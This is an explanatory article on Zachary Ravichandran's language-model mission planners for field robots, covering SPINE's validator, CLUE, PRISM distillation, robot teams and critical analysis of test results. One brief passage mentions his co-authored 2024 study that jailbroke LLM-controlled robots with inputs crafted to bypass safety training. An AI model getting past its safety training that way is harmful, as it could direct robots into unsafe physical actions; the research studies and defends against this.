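# Zachary Ravichandran's research on language-model mission planning for field robots

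## Ravichandran's work and the problem of incomplete instructions

Zachary Ravichandran is a robotics researcher at the University of Pennsylvania. He builds planners, the software that decides what a robot does next, mostly for outdoor robots that take instructions in ordinary language. His planners rely on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text that can interpret instructions and write plans. People rarely spell out everything they want, and outdoor robots rarely have a full map, so much of his work is about getting a robot to fill in the missing information without making things up. Since 2024 he has also worked on stopping such robots from doing harm.

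A mission from his best-known planner shows how much an instruction can leave out. In *SPINE*, Ravichandran, Murali and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated ground robot the order "Communications are down. Can you figure out why?" The robot starts with a rough map that could be drawn from satellite images. It shows roads, cabins, trucks, light poles and two radio towers, plus a bridge and a supply depot that have nothing to do with the problem.

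The order does not mention a tower. The robot has to work out that radio towers are relevant to communications and cabins are not. Its map shows no route to either tower, so it has to drive to the edge of the mapped area and look for a route. When it reaches a tower, it has to ask a question about the camera image, such as "is this radio tower damaged", because finding the tower does not show its condition. It also has to decide whether finding one damaged tower is enough or whether to inspect the other. The SPINE paper lists seven subtasks for this eight-word order.

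Ravichandran and colleagues call this an incomplete specification, meaning that the planner must infer a goal and a sequence of actions that the mission only implies. In another of their missions, a robot is told to help a drone after a chemical spill by checking the places that are not visible from the air. The robot has to infer that these places are the insides of buildings and the ground under trees, and that it should look for people and chemical barrels.

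The map in these missions is a semantic map, a graph with two types of node. A region is a point on open ground that the robot can reach, and an object is a thing it has seen or been told about. A link between two regions means that the robot can drive from one to the other, and a link between an object and a region means that the robot can see the object from there. Nodes can also carry notes in plain text, for example that a car is damaged. So "no route to the tower" means exactly that no chain of region links joins the robot's position to a region from which it could see the tower. The graph is also easy to convert into text, the form a language model needs.

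Ravichandran's newest planner, CLUE, comes with a more formal statement of the problem. Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, separate uncertainty about what matters (and what would count as success) from uncertainty about where it is, and both from uncertainty about what the robot must physically move to make progress. Their example is a search for the barrel with hazardous contents, where tarps hide two of the barrels and the warning signs on them. Each task $\ell$ has a set of goal states $\mathcal{S}^\ell$ which the robot does not know. The episode ends when the robot gives an answer or runs out of actions, and the reward for action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ is

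$$R(s_i,a_i)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ is an answer and } s_i\in\mathcal{S}^\ell\\ -1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ is an answer and } s_i\notin\mathcal{S}^\ell\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Later rewards count for less, so the robot should neither answer too early nor gather facts it doesn't need. In an ordinary search problem, the robot knows what it is looking for but not where to find it, whereas here it may know neither. Nobody can solve this problem exactly in an open outdoor world, so CLUE's LLM instead keeps a running written record of what it has confirmed, what it suspects, what it has ruled out and what is still open.

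### Career and authorship

Ravichandran studied electrical engineering at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and then spent five years at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. In *Designing applications to help humanity in ways both large and small*, a profile for Ravichandran's department at Penn, Contosta traces part of his motivation to pilots he worked with at the laboratory, who had trouble finding people lost in disasters because of the terrain. According to the profile, he wants teams of robots with different abilities to help find survivors, check their vital signs and relay them to first responders.

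His first-authored 2022 paper, which grew out of his years at Lincoln, was about learning to navigate with 3D scene graphs. A scene graph is similar to the semantic map described above, but usually adds a hierarchy, such as objects within rooms within buildings. The paper used graph neural networks, which take a graph as input. His research therefore used graphs to represent the robot's world before it used language models.

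At Penn he joined the GRASP Laboratory, the university's robotics lab, as a doctoral student under Vijay Kumar and George Pappas. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (April 2026) still described him as a doctoral student, and the CLUE paper listed the lab as his affiliation that September. He was very probably still there at the end of the year.

On his own page Ravichandran sorts his research into three directions:

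- **Closed-loop planning** feeds what the robot perceives back into the model's reasoning, with checks on each plan and replanning along the way.
- **On-device models** are compact models that imitate large ones and run on the robot's own computer.
- **Contextual safety** covers both finding the weaknesses of robots that run on such models and building safeguards that take the situation into account. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, give the example of a wet floor sign, which is an obstacle to steer around but also a warning about the floor near it.

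All of this is joint work. He is first author of the papers on SPINE and CLUE, and of four others:

- PRISM, a method for training the small onboard models;
- SPINE-HT, which extends SPINE to teams of different robots;
- RoboGuard, which checks an LLM's plans for safety before the robot acts;
- CORE, which infers safety rules from camera images.

Kumar and Pappas co-authored all six. Ravichandran shares first authorship with Fernando Cladera and Jason Hughes on a 2025 journal paper about field missions with air and ground robots. His page lists him third, behind Cladera and Ian Miller, on a second 2025 field paper, written for a workshop. That entry may be a copying error, because the same eight names appear in the same order under a 2024 workshop paper.

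In research on attacks, Ravichandran was second author, after Alexander Robey, of a 2024 study that jailbroke LLM-controlled robots with inputs written to get past a model's safety training. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) then argued for layered, context-aware safeguards in *Beyond alignment*, published in *Science Robotics*.

### Earlier robots that filled in the gaps

Robots could infer missing parts of an instruction well before anyone put an LLM in charge of planning. At a 2018 conference, Nyga, Roy and colleagues, in *Grounding Robot Plans from Natural Language Instructions with Incomplete World Knowledge*, took orders such as "prepare breakfast" and completed them with a Markov logic network. This is a collection of logical rules about the world, each with a weight for how reliably it holds. One rule might be that empty cartons go in the trash can. The probability of a full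 description $x$ of the situation is

$$P(X=x)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\,n_i(x)\Big),$$

where $n_i(x)$ counts the ways in which rule $i$ holds in $x$, $w_i$ is the rule's weight and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The instruction and the camera fix some of $x$, and the system looks for the plan that best fits them. If the plan calls for milk and there is no milk in view, the association between milk and fridges gives the robot a place to look. If the system has no procedure for the task at all, it asks the user.

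The basic method of guessing the missing piece and then going to check already existed in 2018, but Nyga and colleagues' version lacked breadth. They used a dictionary-like database of word relations and trained the weights on 30 cooking instruction sheets and five descriptions of household tasks, which are very different from tasks involving storm damage and radio towers.

A year later Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Understand Incomplete Natural Language Instructions Using Commonsense Reasoning*, got common sense from a language model instead. Given "pour me some water", their system detected that the destination was missing, tried each object on the table in that slot and kept the version that the model scored as most probable. With six candidates to choose from, it picked the right one 70% of the time across eleven kitchen verbs. Counting how often the words occur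 together got 62% overall, but did better for "pour" itself, 74% to 60%. The language model's advantage was modest, and it only had to supply a single word, whereas the communications mission leaves out nearly the whole task.

### Planners in 2024

By the time SPINE appeared, robots could map and plan as they went, some over large outdoor areas. But planners for object search and inspection typically needed an explicit target. The SPINE paper's example of an order that suits them is to inspect all the antennas in Zone A. A robot told only that "communications are down" has to work out for itself what to inspect.

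Formal planning languages could express more complicated missions. The most common is linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. With $F$ for "at some point from now on", one could write an inspection of two towers as

$$F\big(\text{inspected}(t_1)\wedge F\,\text{inspected}(t_2)\big).$$

A planner can turn such a formula into behaviour that satisfies it by construction, but someone has to write the formula first. In *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models*, Quartey, Rosen and colleagues attribute the limited use of temporal logic to the expertise this takes.

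Their own planner, LIMP, uses an LLM to do the translation. It succeeded on 79% of instructions with complex constraints on space and time, compared with 38% for the baselines. The LLM handles the notation, but most of the difficulty in the communications mission comes earlier, in deciding that $t_1$ and $t_2$ should be radio towers. LIMP's tests included a little of this, such as an instruction that says the speaker likes fruit and asks for something the speaker would like on the yellow sofa. LIMP also didn't need a prebuilt semantic map, though it assumed that the robot had already toured the space and recorded its geometry.

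Another group of planners had an LLM choose the robot's actions directly. SayCan (2022) drew on a set of learned behaviours, and SayPlan (2023) planned over a scene graph. Ravichandran and colleagues class both among the planners that need a map in advance. Other LLM planners did take in new perceptions during a task, but by the same account they either only detected objects or were built for small indoor spaces, where rooms and walls structure the search. Ravichandran and colleagues have a rival system, and their account describes what planners "typically" did. Quartey and colleagues do make a similar complaint about maps, though about earlier planners based on temporal logic.

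Ravichandran's later experiments give some idea of how much assuming a known, reliable map hurts performance. Ravichandran and colleagues ran CLUE on 15 real-world tasks with a four-legged Spot robot, once per task. CLUE solved 13, and an "oracle" version that received step-by-step instructions solved 14. A planner modeled on earlier work solved only 3. It had the same map and actions but could not account for errors in the map's results, so it went to the first match and stopped there even if the match was a false positive.

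They also tried a system that captions everything the robot sees and searches the captions afterwards. It solved 2 of 9 tasks, partly because captions written without knowledge of the task tend to omit the details needed for it. Fifteen single runs is a small sample, and the team set up the comparisons itself, but the gap between 13 and 3 is hard to attribute to chance.

### Planning on an unfinished map

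If the map is incomplete, a plan made at the start will probably be wrong somewhere. The usual remedy is receding-horizon planning: plan several steps ahead, carry out the first, then plan again with whatever the robot has learned. In the SPINE paper's notation, the planner $\pi$ at step $k$ takes the mission $S$, the current map $M_k$ and the actions so far, and returns actions up to some horizon $H$:

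$$\pi(S, M_k, a_{1:k}) \rightarrow a_{k+1:H}.$$

The subscript on $M$ is important because the map at step $k+1$ may contain a road or a fence that was missing from the map at step $k$.

One worked example in SPINE's prompt (the standing instructions the LLM receives) is about finding a shovel. The map shows two sheds and no shovel. The first plan is to visit the field by one shed and look around, then do the same at the other. The robot finds no shovel at the first field, so the new plan keeps only the second visit. There the robot's perception system adds a shovel to the map, and the next plan is only to tell the user. If the shovel had been at the first shed, the planner could have dropped the second visit.

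The LLM is good at the guess that shovels are found near sheds. It is less good at sticking to the map. Ravichandran and colleagues report that the model tends to hallucinate connections between places, as well as places to explore. They don't say why, but the way language models work suggests a reason. As Chen and colleagues explain, a language model assigns a probability to a sequence of words $u_1,\dots,u_T$ by predicting each word from the ones before it:

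$$p(u_1,\dots,u_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(u_t\mid u_1,\dots,u_{t-1}).$$

This formula has no term for the actual terrain. If a map has regions named ground_2, ground_7 and ground_10, a plan to drive straight from ground_2 to ground_10 reads well whether or not the two are linked. This can only be part of the explanation, because the map is in the prompt and does shift the probabilities, and modern models get a lot of further training that the formula leaves out.

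The 2019 system avoided the problem because it scored only combinations of objects that the robot had detected. A planner for incomplete missions can't do the same, because it has to consider things that are not on the map. SPINE's model is prompted to do so, and in the shovel example it lists an "unobserved" shovel as relevant to its goal. The model's output looks much the same whether it is making a good guess about an unseen shovel or a bad guess about an unseen road. Under the prompt's rules, the robot can drive between regions only where the map lists a connection. The model still proposed connections that did not exist, so SPINE checks every plan with separate code before the robot moves.

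## How the SPINE planner works and what its tests showed

SPINE combines an LLM that writes plans, a library of eight robot behaviours, and a validator, ordinary code that checks each plan against the map. Ravichandran and colleagues presented it at the robotics conference ICRA in 2025. Some earlier planners also checked a model's plans and returned the errors to it, but SPINE does this while the map is still growing, so its checks have to allow for ground the robot hasn't seen yet.

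### One planning cycle

The model works entirely from text. The fixed part of its prompt describes its role, the format of map updates and the available behaviours, then gives planning advice and five worked examples. Ravichandran and colleagues wrote the advice to prevent mistakes they had seen during development. For example, the model should check whether a path is clear by mapping the region and looking for obstacles instead of exploring around it. One of the worked examples, the shovel search, ends with a second question about how many grocery stores are currently in the scene. The correct plan is to answer immediately, because the question is only about what the map already shows.

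When a mission starts, the system adds the user's order and the full map to the prompt, with the map written as lists of objects, regions and links. After that, the model receives only changes to the map, such as a new object, a deleted link or a note on a node. In the communications mission, the planner receives the finding that a tower is rusted as a note on the tower's node. Past plans, updates and error messages stay in the prompt so the model can use them when it plans again.

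The model's reply has four fields: its goal, the parts of the map relevant to that goal, its reasoning, and a list of actions. The actions come last, so the stated goal and reasoning can influence them. In *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments*, Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) use SPINE as the planner for a ground robot that works with a drone. They say that requiring the model to give its reasoning reduces hallucinations, but they cite earlier research for this and did not test it themselves.

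Each action is a call to one of eight behaviours. Four move the robot and extend its map, two control what it perceives, and two let it talk to the user.

| Behaviour | Input | What the robot does | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| `goto` | a region | drives there by the shortest path on the map | syntax, reachability |
| `map_region` | a region | drives there and reports the objects it detects | syntax, reachability |
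| `explore_region` | a region and a radius | drives there and looks for new regions around it | syntax, reachability, explorability |
| `extend_map` | a coordinate | tries to add a new region at that point | syntax, explorability |
| `inspect` | an object and a question | drives to the object, takes an image and gets an answer about it | syntax, reachability |
| `set_labels` | a list of object types | looks for these types from now on | syntax |
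| `clarify` | a question | asks the user for more information | syntax |
| `answer` | a message | reports to the user and ends the mission | syntax |

`inspect` gets its answer from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and text as input. The planner needs `set_labels` because the robot's object detector searches only for the object types it receives as text. In the chemical spill mission, the planner has to list people and barrels before the detector can find any.

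Given a region at $(x,y)$ and a radius $r$, `explore_region` has the robot try to add new regions at $(x\pm r,\,y)$ and $(x,\,y\pm r)$, then map those it added. The prompt recommends `explore_region` when the goal is close and `extend_map` when it is more than about ten metres away.

Once a plan passes the validator, the robot carries out the first action and its mapping software updates the graph. The LLM then plans again using the updated graph. A laser scanner tracks the robot's movement and shows which ground is free. A depth camera locates objects, and the VLM adds descriptions. Object detection runs about five times a second and the VLM about once a second, all on the robot's computer. Only the LLM ran elsewhere, so the robot needed an internet connection until the team trained smaller onboard models.

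### What the validator checks

The syntax constraint requires the model to call an existing behaviour with the right kind of input. If the model misspells a function or passes a wrong argument, the error message identifies the mistake.

A destination is reachable if a chain of region links on the current map connects it to the robot. For example, a call to drive from ground_2 to ground_10 passes if the map links both to ground_7, even without a direct link between them. The model only names the destination and a standard graph search finds the route, so the model has fewer chances to include a nonexistent road in the route.

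If no chain exists, the validator returns a message that names the unreachable region and ends with "Consider exploring, and update your plan accordingly." It also suggests places to explore, starting from the reachable region closest to the goal. The model then writes a new plan. If it can't produce a valid one, SPINE notifies the user.

The validator applies these two checks to the whole list of actions before it handles any exploration, and it sends the plan back if it finds even one error. It uses the current map, so a plan can't include a drive to a region that the robot might discover only while carrying out the plan. But the prompt contains a placeholder called `replan`, presumably so that the model can mark the point where more information should be available.

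Explorability requires an obstacle-free path from the robot to the place to be explored. The LLM may propose a point beyond the area the robot's sensors have covered, so often the path cannot be checked in advance. Rejecting every such point would make exploration impossible, and sending the robot straight there could be dangerous.

SPINE instead approaches the point in stages. It samples points near the proposed goal that the robot can already reach, picks the best one and drives there. The sensors now cover more ground, so it samples again from the new position. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the chosen point only as the "best fit", but the prompt promises the closest feasible region, so the rule is probably something like

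$$x_{t+1}=\arg\min_{x\in F_t}\lVert x-g\rVert,$$

where $g$ is the proposed goal and $F_t$ is the free ground that the robot can reach after $t$ moves. The procedure ends when the robot arrives or meets an obstacle, and in the second case the model receives a message that exploration stopped there. A rule like this could easily stop at a long fence with a gap further along, and the model would then have to propose a way around.

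All of these checks depend on the accuracy of the map. Cladera and colleagues point out that the spatial constraints depend on perception. One of SPINE's prior maps, made from overhead images, had links that ran through part of a building. The validator would accept a route along such a link, and the mistake would become apparent only when the robot tried to drive it. The constraints also don't test whether a feasible plan is harmless.

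### The river example

In one example from the SPINE paper, a user tells the robot, "I need to cross the river." The map has two regions, one of them a dock, and no boat.

The order doesn't mention a boat either, so the model has to infer that a boat would get the user across and that boats are usually found near docks. It first calls `set_labels(boat)` so that the detector will recognise a boat if one comes into view, then has the robot explore around the dock. The validator can confirm that the dock is on the map and that the robot can get there, but it can't check the guess about boats, which only has to be good enough to justify the drive.

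At the dock, the detector finds a boat, and the mapping software adds it to the graph as a new object. The model receives this update and plans again. The search is complete, so the new plan is a single `answer` telling the user that there is a boat near the dock. If the robot had found nothing, the model would have had to choose between searching further and stopping, and none of the three constraints would have helped it decide.

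### The 2024 experiments

Ravichandran and colleagues tested SPINE with GPT-4 on wheeled robots made by Clearpath, using a Husky in a photorealistic simulator and a real Jackal in an office park. The simulated area covered more than 40,000 square metres and the office park more than 20,000.

There were five missions, each with two to eight implied subtasks. The simulated missions included the communications failure and two others. In one of those two, the user wants to know whether a storm has affected a supply delivery, and the robot has to discover that the bridge on the way to the depot is blocked. In the other, a robot sent to collect supplies from a boat has stopped communicating. It could be at any of three docks, the map has a gap on the way to each, and the robot is near the third.

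The real robot ran the chemical spill mission and a second mission to find out whether recent construction had affected the route to a dock. The map was based on an outdated satellite image, and a new fence blocked the route. A run counted as a success if the robot found the fence and told the user.

One baseline received step-by-step instructions from a person, so it did not have to infer anything. The other mapped the whole area first and then planned with an LLM, as several earlier planners did, but it could still discover new objects along the way.

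| Setting and method | Success | Time | Distance | User instructions | LLM queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, SPINE | 94.3% | 536.6 s | 312.4 m | 1 | 6.6 |
| Simulation, full map first | 100% | 1,244.7 s | 677.4 m | 1 | 1.7 |
| Simulation, step by step | 100% | 523 s | 292 m | 4 | 8.6 |
| Real robot, SPINE | 100% | 1,126 s | 224 m | 1 | 8.3 |
| Real robot, full map first | 100% | 3,701 s | 570.8 m | 1 | 1.4 |
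| Real robot, step by step | 100% | 1,035 s | 202 m | 5 | 8.6 |

Mapping everything first took 2.3 times as long as SPINE in simulation and 3.3 times as long on the real robot, and the robot drove 2.2 and 2.5 times as far. Missions took 3% longer with SPINE than with step-by-step instructions in simulation and 9% longer on the real robot, and the robot drove 7% and 11% farther. Part of this extra distance may arise because the model sometimes sends the robot to the farther places first when a mission involves several. Ravichandran and colleagues mention this weakness in an early version of the paper.

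A full map would be more worthwhile if many missions shared it. If a robot with a finished map needs about as long per mission as one with step-by-step instructions, then mapping the office park took about 3,701 − 1,035 ≈ 2,670 seconds, and SPINE lost only about 90 seconds per mission by working without a map. Making the map would save time overall after roughly thirty missions, provided that nothing changed in the meantime, which is a strong assumption for missions about storms and new construction.

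SPINE also reduced human effort substantially, needing one instruction per mission instead of the step-by-step baseline's four or five. The exact figure for SPINE is slightly uncertain. In the early version, Ravichandran and colleagues reported it as a percentage of the baseline, which works out to about 1.3 instructions per mission in both settings, so the operator may have stepped in occasionally.

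But neither baseline had to solve the same problem as SPINE, because one had a complete map and the other had a person who knew what to do. The results show that SPINE does almost as well as a robot with much better instructions and is much faster than one that has to map everything. They don't show whether it beats another planner given the same partial map and vague order, which would be a harder test.

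### Failures and sample size

All the failures in simulation came from the communications mission. In some runs the robot inspected the first radio tower, found it damaged and ended the mission without visiting the second. Ravichandran and colleagues call this behaviour correct but not complete. A damaged tower explains the outage, but a repair crew would want to know about both towers.

The validator could not have prevented this, because `answer` only has to satisfy the syntax constraint. SPINE checks whether the robot can reach a tower, but it doesn't check the model's decision that the robot has seen enough to stop.

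On the real robot, the problem was the laser scanner, which could not detect anything closer than about one metre. When the robot came too close to an obstacle, the obstacle disappeared from its map and the robot tried to drive through it, so a person had to take over. The obstacle reappeared once the robot had moved away. This also happened when the robot was following step-by-step instructions, so the LLM was not the cause.

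The 100% success rate on the real robot therefore refers to the planner's decisions, and the robot did not always complete the drive unaided. The rate also seems to be based on very few runs. *Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field* (Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues, 2025) lists results for eight missions from two earlier papers. Five also appear in the paper by Cladera and colleagues, so the other three are probably the original SPINE tests. Their average distance is 229 metres, close to the 224 metres in the SPINE paper. Each of the three ran once, and two needed a brief manual takeover after the robot missed an obstacle. A planner that succeeds half the time would still get three out of three one time in eight.

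The number of runs behind the 94.3% result in simulation is less clear. Ravichandran and colleagues ran each mission one to three times, with different starting conditions and prior maps, so three simulated missions would give at most nine runs. But a simple share of successes can't come to 94.3% with fewer than 35 runs. The figure may include partial credit for unfinished missions, or there may have been more runs than the description suggests.

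Ravichandran and his coauthors attribute the better result on the real robot to the smaller area. A simpler explanation is that the two-tower mission, the only one that caused failures, was one of the simulated missions.

A later, larger test in *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention* (Ravichandran, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of the planner's reliability. SPINE, running with the newer GPT-4o, succeeded on 98.07% of 45 tasks, many of them easy, such as going to a desk. The success rate was 83.3% on tasks that combined an incomplete instruction with the exploration of unknown ground, the situation SPINE was built for, and 100% in every other category.

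### SPINE without its validator

Ravichandran and colleagues also measured how much the validator contributes. They gave SPINE the same mission with and without it, randomly removing up to half of the prior map, and averaged the results over four trials. Validation made little difference when the map was nearly complete but helped more as the map shrank. Without it, the model's invented links and exploration goals could reach the robot.

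The direction of this effect is believable even with so few trials. With a good map, the model can copy real regions and links from its prompt, but with half the map gone it has to propose more places that aren't listed there. The size of the effect is much less certain, since one run out of four changes the success rate by 25 percentage points.

In their field paper, Ravichandran and colleagues conclude from this experiment that even minimal feedback, such as an explanation of why a plan was infeasible, significantly improves performance, but the experiment doesn't quite establish that. Removing the validator takes away the error messages, the block on bad plans, and the procedure for approaching unknown ground in stages, and any of the three could account for most of the gain. Testing a version of SPINE that rejected bad plans without explaining why would have separated the effect of the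 feedback from that of the block.

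## Field deployments, onboard models and robot teams

In its first tests, SPINE used an LLM accessed over the internet to direct one robot around an office park. This setup was harder to sustain on longer missions because the connection could drop, the starting map could be too sparse, and some jobs needed more than one kind of robot.

### Longer missions

In their 2025 field paper, Ravichandran and colleagues report 14 runs of the SPINE planner on a Jackal robot, with GPT-4o as the planner's LLM. SPINE completed 12. Both failures came from the longest mission, which began with the order "I heard of activity near the red houses. Go check" and took the robot about 1,200 metres through a large rural site. SPINE completed this mission once in three attempts, so the claim that it works at kilometre scale depends on one successful run. It completed all 11 runs of the other seven missions, whose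 average distances ranged from 132 to 450 metres.

Neither failure was a planning mistake. In one, wind blew leaves around the robot's laser scanner. The robot tracks its position by comparing successive scans, so the moving leaves made its position estimate wrong, and it never recovered. In the other, the robot lost its connection and could no longer query the LLM.

The connection took a lot of equipment. Mesh radios, which pass messages from one to the next, linked the robot to a 5G or satellite internet connection. To extend the range, the team had to carry relay radios to suitable spots and set up separate frequencies. Ravichandran and colleagues suggest that a robot should at least be able to operate alone long enough to get back into range.

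### Maps from a drone

SPINE also depends on its starting map. In *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments*, Cladera and colleagues sent a ground robot to a simulated chemical spill 100 metres away. The robot failed all three attempts without a starting map, succeeded in all three with a full map made from satellite images, and succeeded in five of six with a map that a drone built during the mission. If the drone's map were no better than no map, a difference at least this large between the two would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

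Cladera and colleagues conclude that the LLM could not explore robustly, which left the ground robot dependent on the drone. This is an awkward result for a planner designed to work on unfinished maps. In the 2024 tests, SPINE had part of a map to start from.

SPINE infers which types of object matter to the mission, and the ground robot sends the list to the drone. For a report of construction on some nearby roads, the list included cranes, excavators, hard hats and barriers. An image model on the drone then outlines any roads and any objects on the list. If the largest patch of road fills more than 20% of the image, the mapping software adds a region at the point in the patch farthest from its edges and links it to the nearest region already on the drone's map. Regions and objects are both nodes in the resulting graph, which SPINE can use directly.

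After a set time, the drone flies towards the ground robot's last known position and sends it the map. The two robots don't have to stay in contact, although the ground robot still needs its link to the LLM. The map is a graph of only 12 to 17 kilobytes after a kilometre of flight, compared with 530 to 699 kilobytes for the detailed map image the drone sent in the group's earlier system.

Some links on these maps are wrong. If the robot's motion controller can't drive it along a link within a time limit, SPINE deletes the link and plans again. It deleted 8 and 15 links in two longer demonstrations, each about 700 metres or more. An operator sent roughly one message every two minutes, so these demonstrations don't show how well the robots would do with a single instruction. The ground robot drove itself 90% of the time in one demonstration and 93% in the other. People took over mostly because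 of moving buses and trucks, or because the robot failed to detect a curb, puddle or pothole.

The object detector made a different kind of mistake. During a search for road construction, it labelled ordinary cars as construction vehicles, buildings as safety barriers and a puddle as a construction worker. If "car" is missing from the detector's list, "construction vehicle" may be the best match for a car. This can happen because the planner chooses the labels, and it lists objects relevant to the mission but leaves out ordinary things that look similar. Cladera and colleagues reduced a related problem, in which cars and buildings were mistaken for road, by adding cars and buildings to the list as things to recognise and ignore.

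Ravichandran and colleagues later built a similar comparison into CLUE. For each point $j$ on the map, CLUE calculates a confidence

$$\kappa_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j}+\sum_b e^{s_{b,j}}},$$

where $s_j$ measures how well the point matches the thing the robot is looking for and $s_{b,j}$ how well it matches a background concept $b$, such as "wall" or "ground". A point that matches "wall" as well as it matches "barrel" can't score above one half. This would help with the cars only if "car" were among the background concepts, but CLUE can also send the robot to take a closer look.

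### Modular and end-to-end systems

Ravichandran and colleagues use their field experience to argue for modular systems, in which an LLM chooses among well-understood behaviours and conventional software handles obstacles and motion. The alternative is an end-to-end model, which turns sensor data and an instruction directly into a plan or even motor commands. They worry that such a model will sometimes produce an infeasible or unsafe plan and give little indication of why. In a modular system, a validator can reject such a plan before the robot moves. A modular system is also easier to transfer to a different robot. SPINE could direct both a wheeled robot and a drone because it only chooses destinations and actions, whereas a model that outputs motor commands has to handle each machine's dynamics.

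Their evidence for this is an experiment in which SPINE did worse without its validator. The experiment didn't include an end-to-end model, so it supports using a validator in a modular system but not choosing a modular system over an end-to-end one.

The deployments could also support the case for end-to-end models. SPINE's planner works from a text version of the map, so it lacks any information that the mapping software leaves out. Cladera and colleagues acknowledge that their mapping process loses information. If the software misses a curb, the validator will approve a route over it, even if the curb is obvious in the camera image. A model trained on images and driving together might learn to avoid curbs without anyone writing a curb detector. Ravichandran and colleagues accept part of this argument in the CLUE paper, where they write that direct planning "excels at implicit semantic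 reasoning" but often lacks formal safety guarantees and struggles when the robot has to react quickly.

The reply is most convincing on perception. It is weaker on the lost connection, because a large end-to-end model would need either the same radio link or a much bigger onboard computer. A plan that may take half an hour to carry out would also still need to be checked.

A robot could combine the two approaches. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes learned skills whose effects a symbolic planner can predict, so the planner can combine them into sequences that nobody has demonstrated. In SPINE, a learned skill could drive the robot to the next region, dealing with any curbs on the way, while the system kept its graph and validator.

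### PRISM: a planner small enough for the robot

Running the language model on the robot would remove the need for the radio link, but a modern onboard graphics processor has only about 5 to 20 gigabytes of memory, and the models that fit are less capable. When Ravichandran and colleagues had a robot look for injured people, a vision-language model with 70 billion parameters identified blood on a person's clothes and labeled the person as injured. A model with 7 billion parameters also identified the blood but then labeled the person as not injured.

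Their field paper includes a first attempt at distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. They trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on plans by GPT-4o. It planned 8 of 11 short missions correctly, compared with 1 before training and 11 for GPT-4o. It also ran aboard a drone, where it got 3 of 4 simple missions right on the first try and confused two parking lots in the other. But the training data had no long missions, and the model often failed to adjust its plan when the map changed.

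PRISM, the full method, produces longer examples. Ravichandran and colleagues generate them entirely in text:

1. GPT-4o invents an environment in the planner's own format, with tasks that make sense there.
2. PRISM hides a random part of the environment.
3. The original planner, running on GPT-4o, works on the task. After each action, PRISM reveals what the robot would have found, such as the objects in a region it has just mapped.
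4. If the planner reports that it has finished, PRISM keeps the run. If it reaches the maximum number of steps first, PRISM discards the run.
5. The small model trains on the runs that remain.

This requires no simulator, robot or human labelling. The training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_{\text{small}}(a_i^t\mid s_i,h_i^t),$$

where $s_i$ is the task in run $i$, $a_i^t$ is GPT-4o's action at step $t$, and $h_i^t$ is what the planner has seen and done so far. The small model does well by this measure if it gives a high probability to whatever GPT-4o did. The filter in step 4 removes runs that never end, but a run that ends with a wrong answer stays in the data.

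Ravichandran and colleagues trained the SPINE version on 3,200 examples. They also applied PRISM to two planners from other groups, SayCan and LLM-Planner. In these experiments, SayCan directed a simulated arm to rearrange blocks and bowls, and LLM-Planner handled household tasks in a simulator.

| Success rate | SPINE | SayCan | LLM-Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, before training | 13.54% | 10.0% | 1.76% |
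| Llama 3.2, after PRISM | 92.00% | 50.0% | 15.54% |
| GPT-4o | 98.07% | 50.0% | 16.49% |

The paper reports that PRISM brings the small model to "over 93%" of GPT-4o's performance, which is a ratio of their success rates. On the household tasks, the distilled planner succeeded 15.54% of the time and GPT-4o 16.49%, a ratio of about 94%. PRISM copied GPT-4o's planning well, but both models failed about 84% of these tasks because the distilled planner is only as useful as the one it copies.

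For SPINE, the original model performed well, and most of the remaining errors came from exploration tasks. The distilled model succeeded on every mapping task with explicit instructions and 90% of those with incomplete ones. On exploration tasks, it succeeded on 87.5% with explicit instructions and 75% with incomplete ones, compared with 83.3% for GPT-4o on the incomplete ones. There were only 15 exploration tasks, so the difference between 75% and 83.3% is about one task. The untrained model did much worse, failing everything except half of the easiest tasks.

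Two ablations, each removing one part of the method, used 11 of the tasks. The full method solved 10. When the training environments had nothing hidden, the model solved 7 and tended to fail on tasks that needed several rounds of planning. When the unfinished runs stayed in the training data, it solved 5, and it had learned GPT-4o's tendency to repeat an action that wasn't working. The sample is small, but these are the failures you would expect from removing those parts.

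The team also timed 60 queries to each model. GPT-4o took 3.64 seconds on average over a wired connection, and the onboard model was within 0.2 seconds of that. With 200 milliseconds of added delay, to imitate a satellite link and mesh radios, GPT-4o averaged 4.90 seconds. The increase was much larger than 200 milliseconds, presumably because each query involves several exchanges over the network. An extra second or so matters little on a drive of several minutes. The onboard model's bigger advantage is that it works without a connection, which would have removed the cause of one of the two field failures. The distilled models probably share GPT-4o's safety weaknesses, as Ravichandran and colleagues warn.

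### SPINE-HT: dividing a mission among robots

The drone and ground robot described earlier had fixed roles. *Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence* (Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues, 2025) extends SPINE to teams whose members the user describes in ordinary language. One robot might be fast, another might have a strong radio, and a third might lack a camera. The extended system, SPINE-HT, uses GPT-4.1 over the internet, but only the base station needs a steady connection, so the robots can go out of range while they work.

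The LLM turns the mission into a graph of subtasks, with an arrow from one subtask to another if the first has to finish before the second can start. For example, a robot has to find the chemical barrel before a containment package can be delivered. Subtasks that don't depend on each other can run at the same time. A validator like SPINE's checks that every subtask is possible on the current map.

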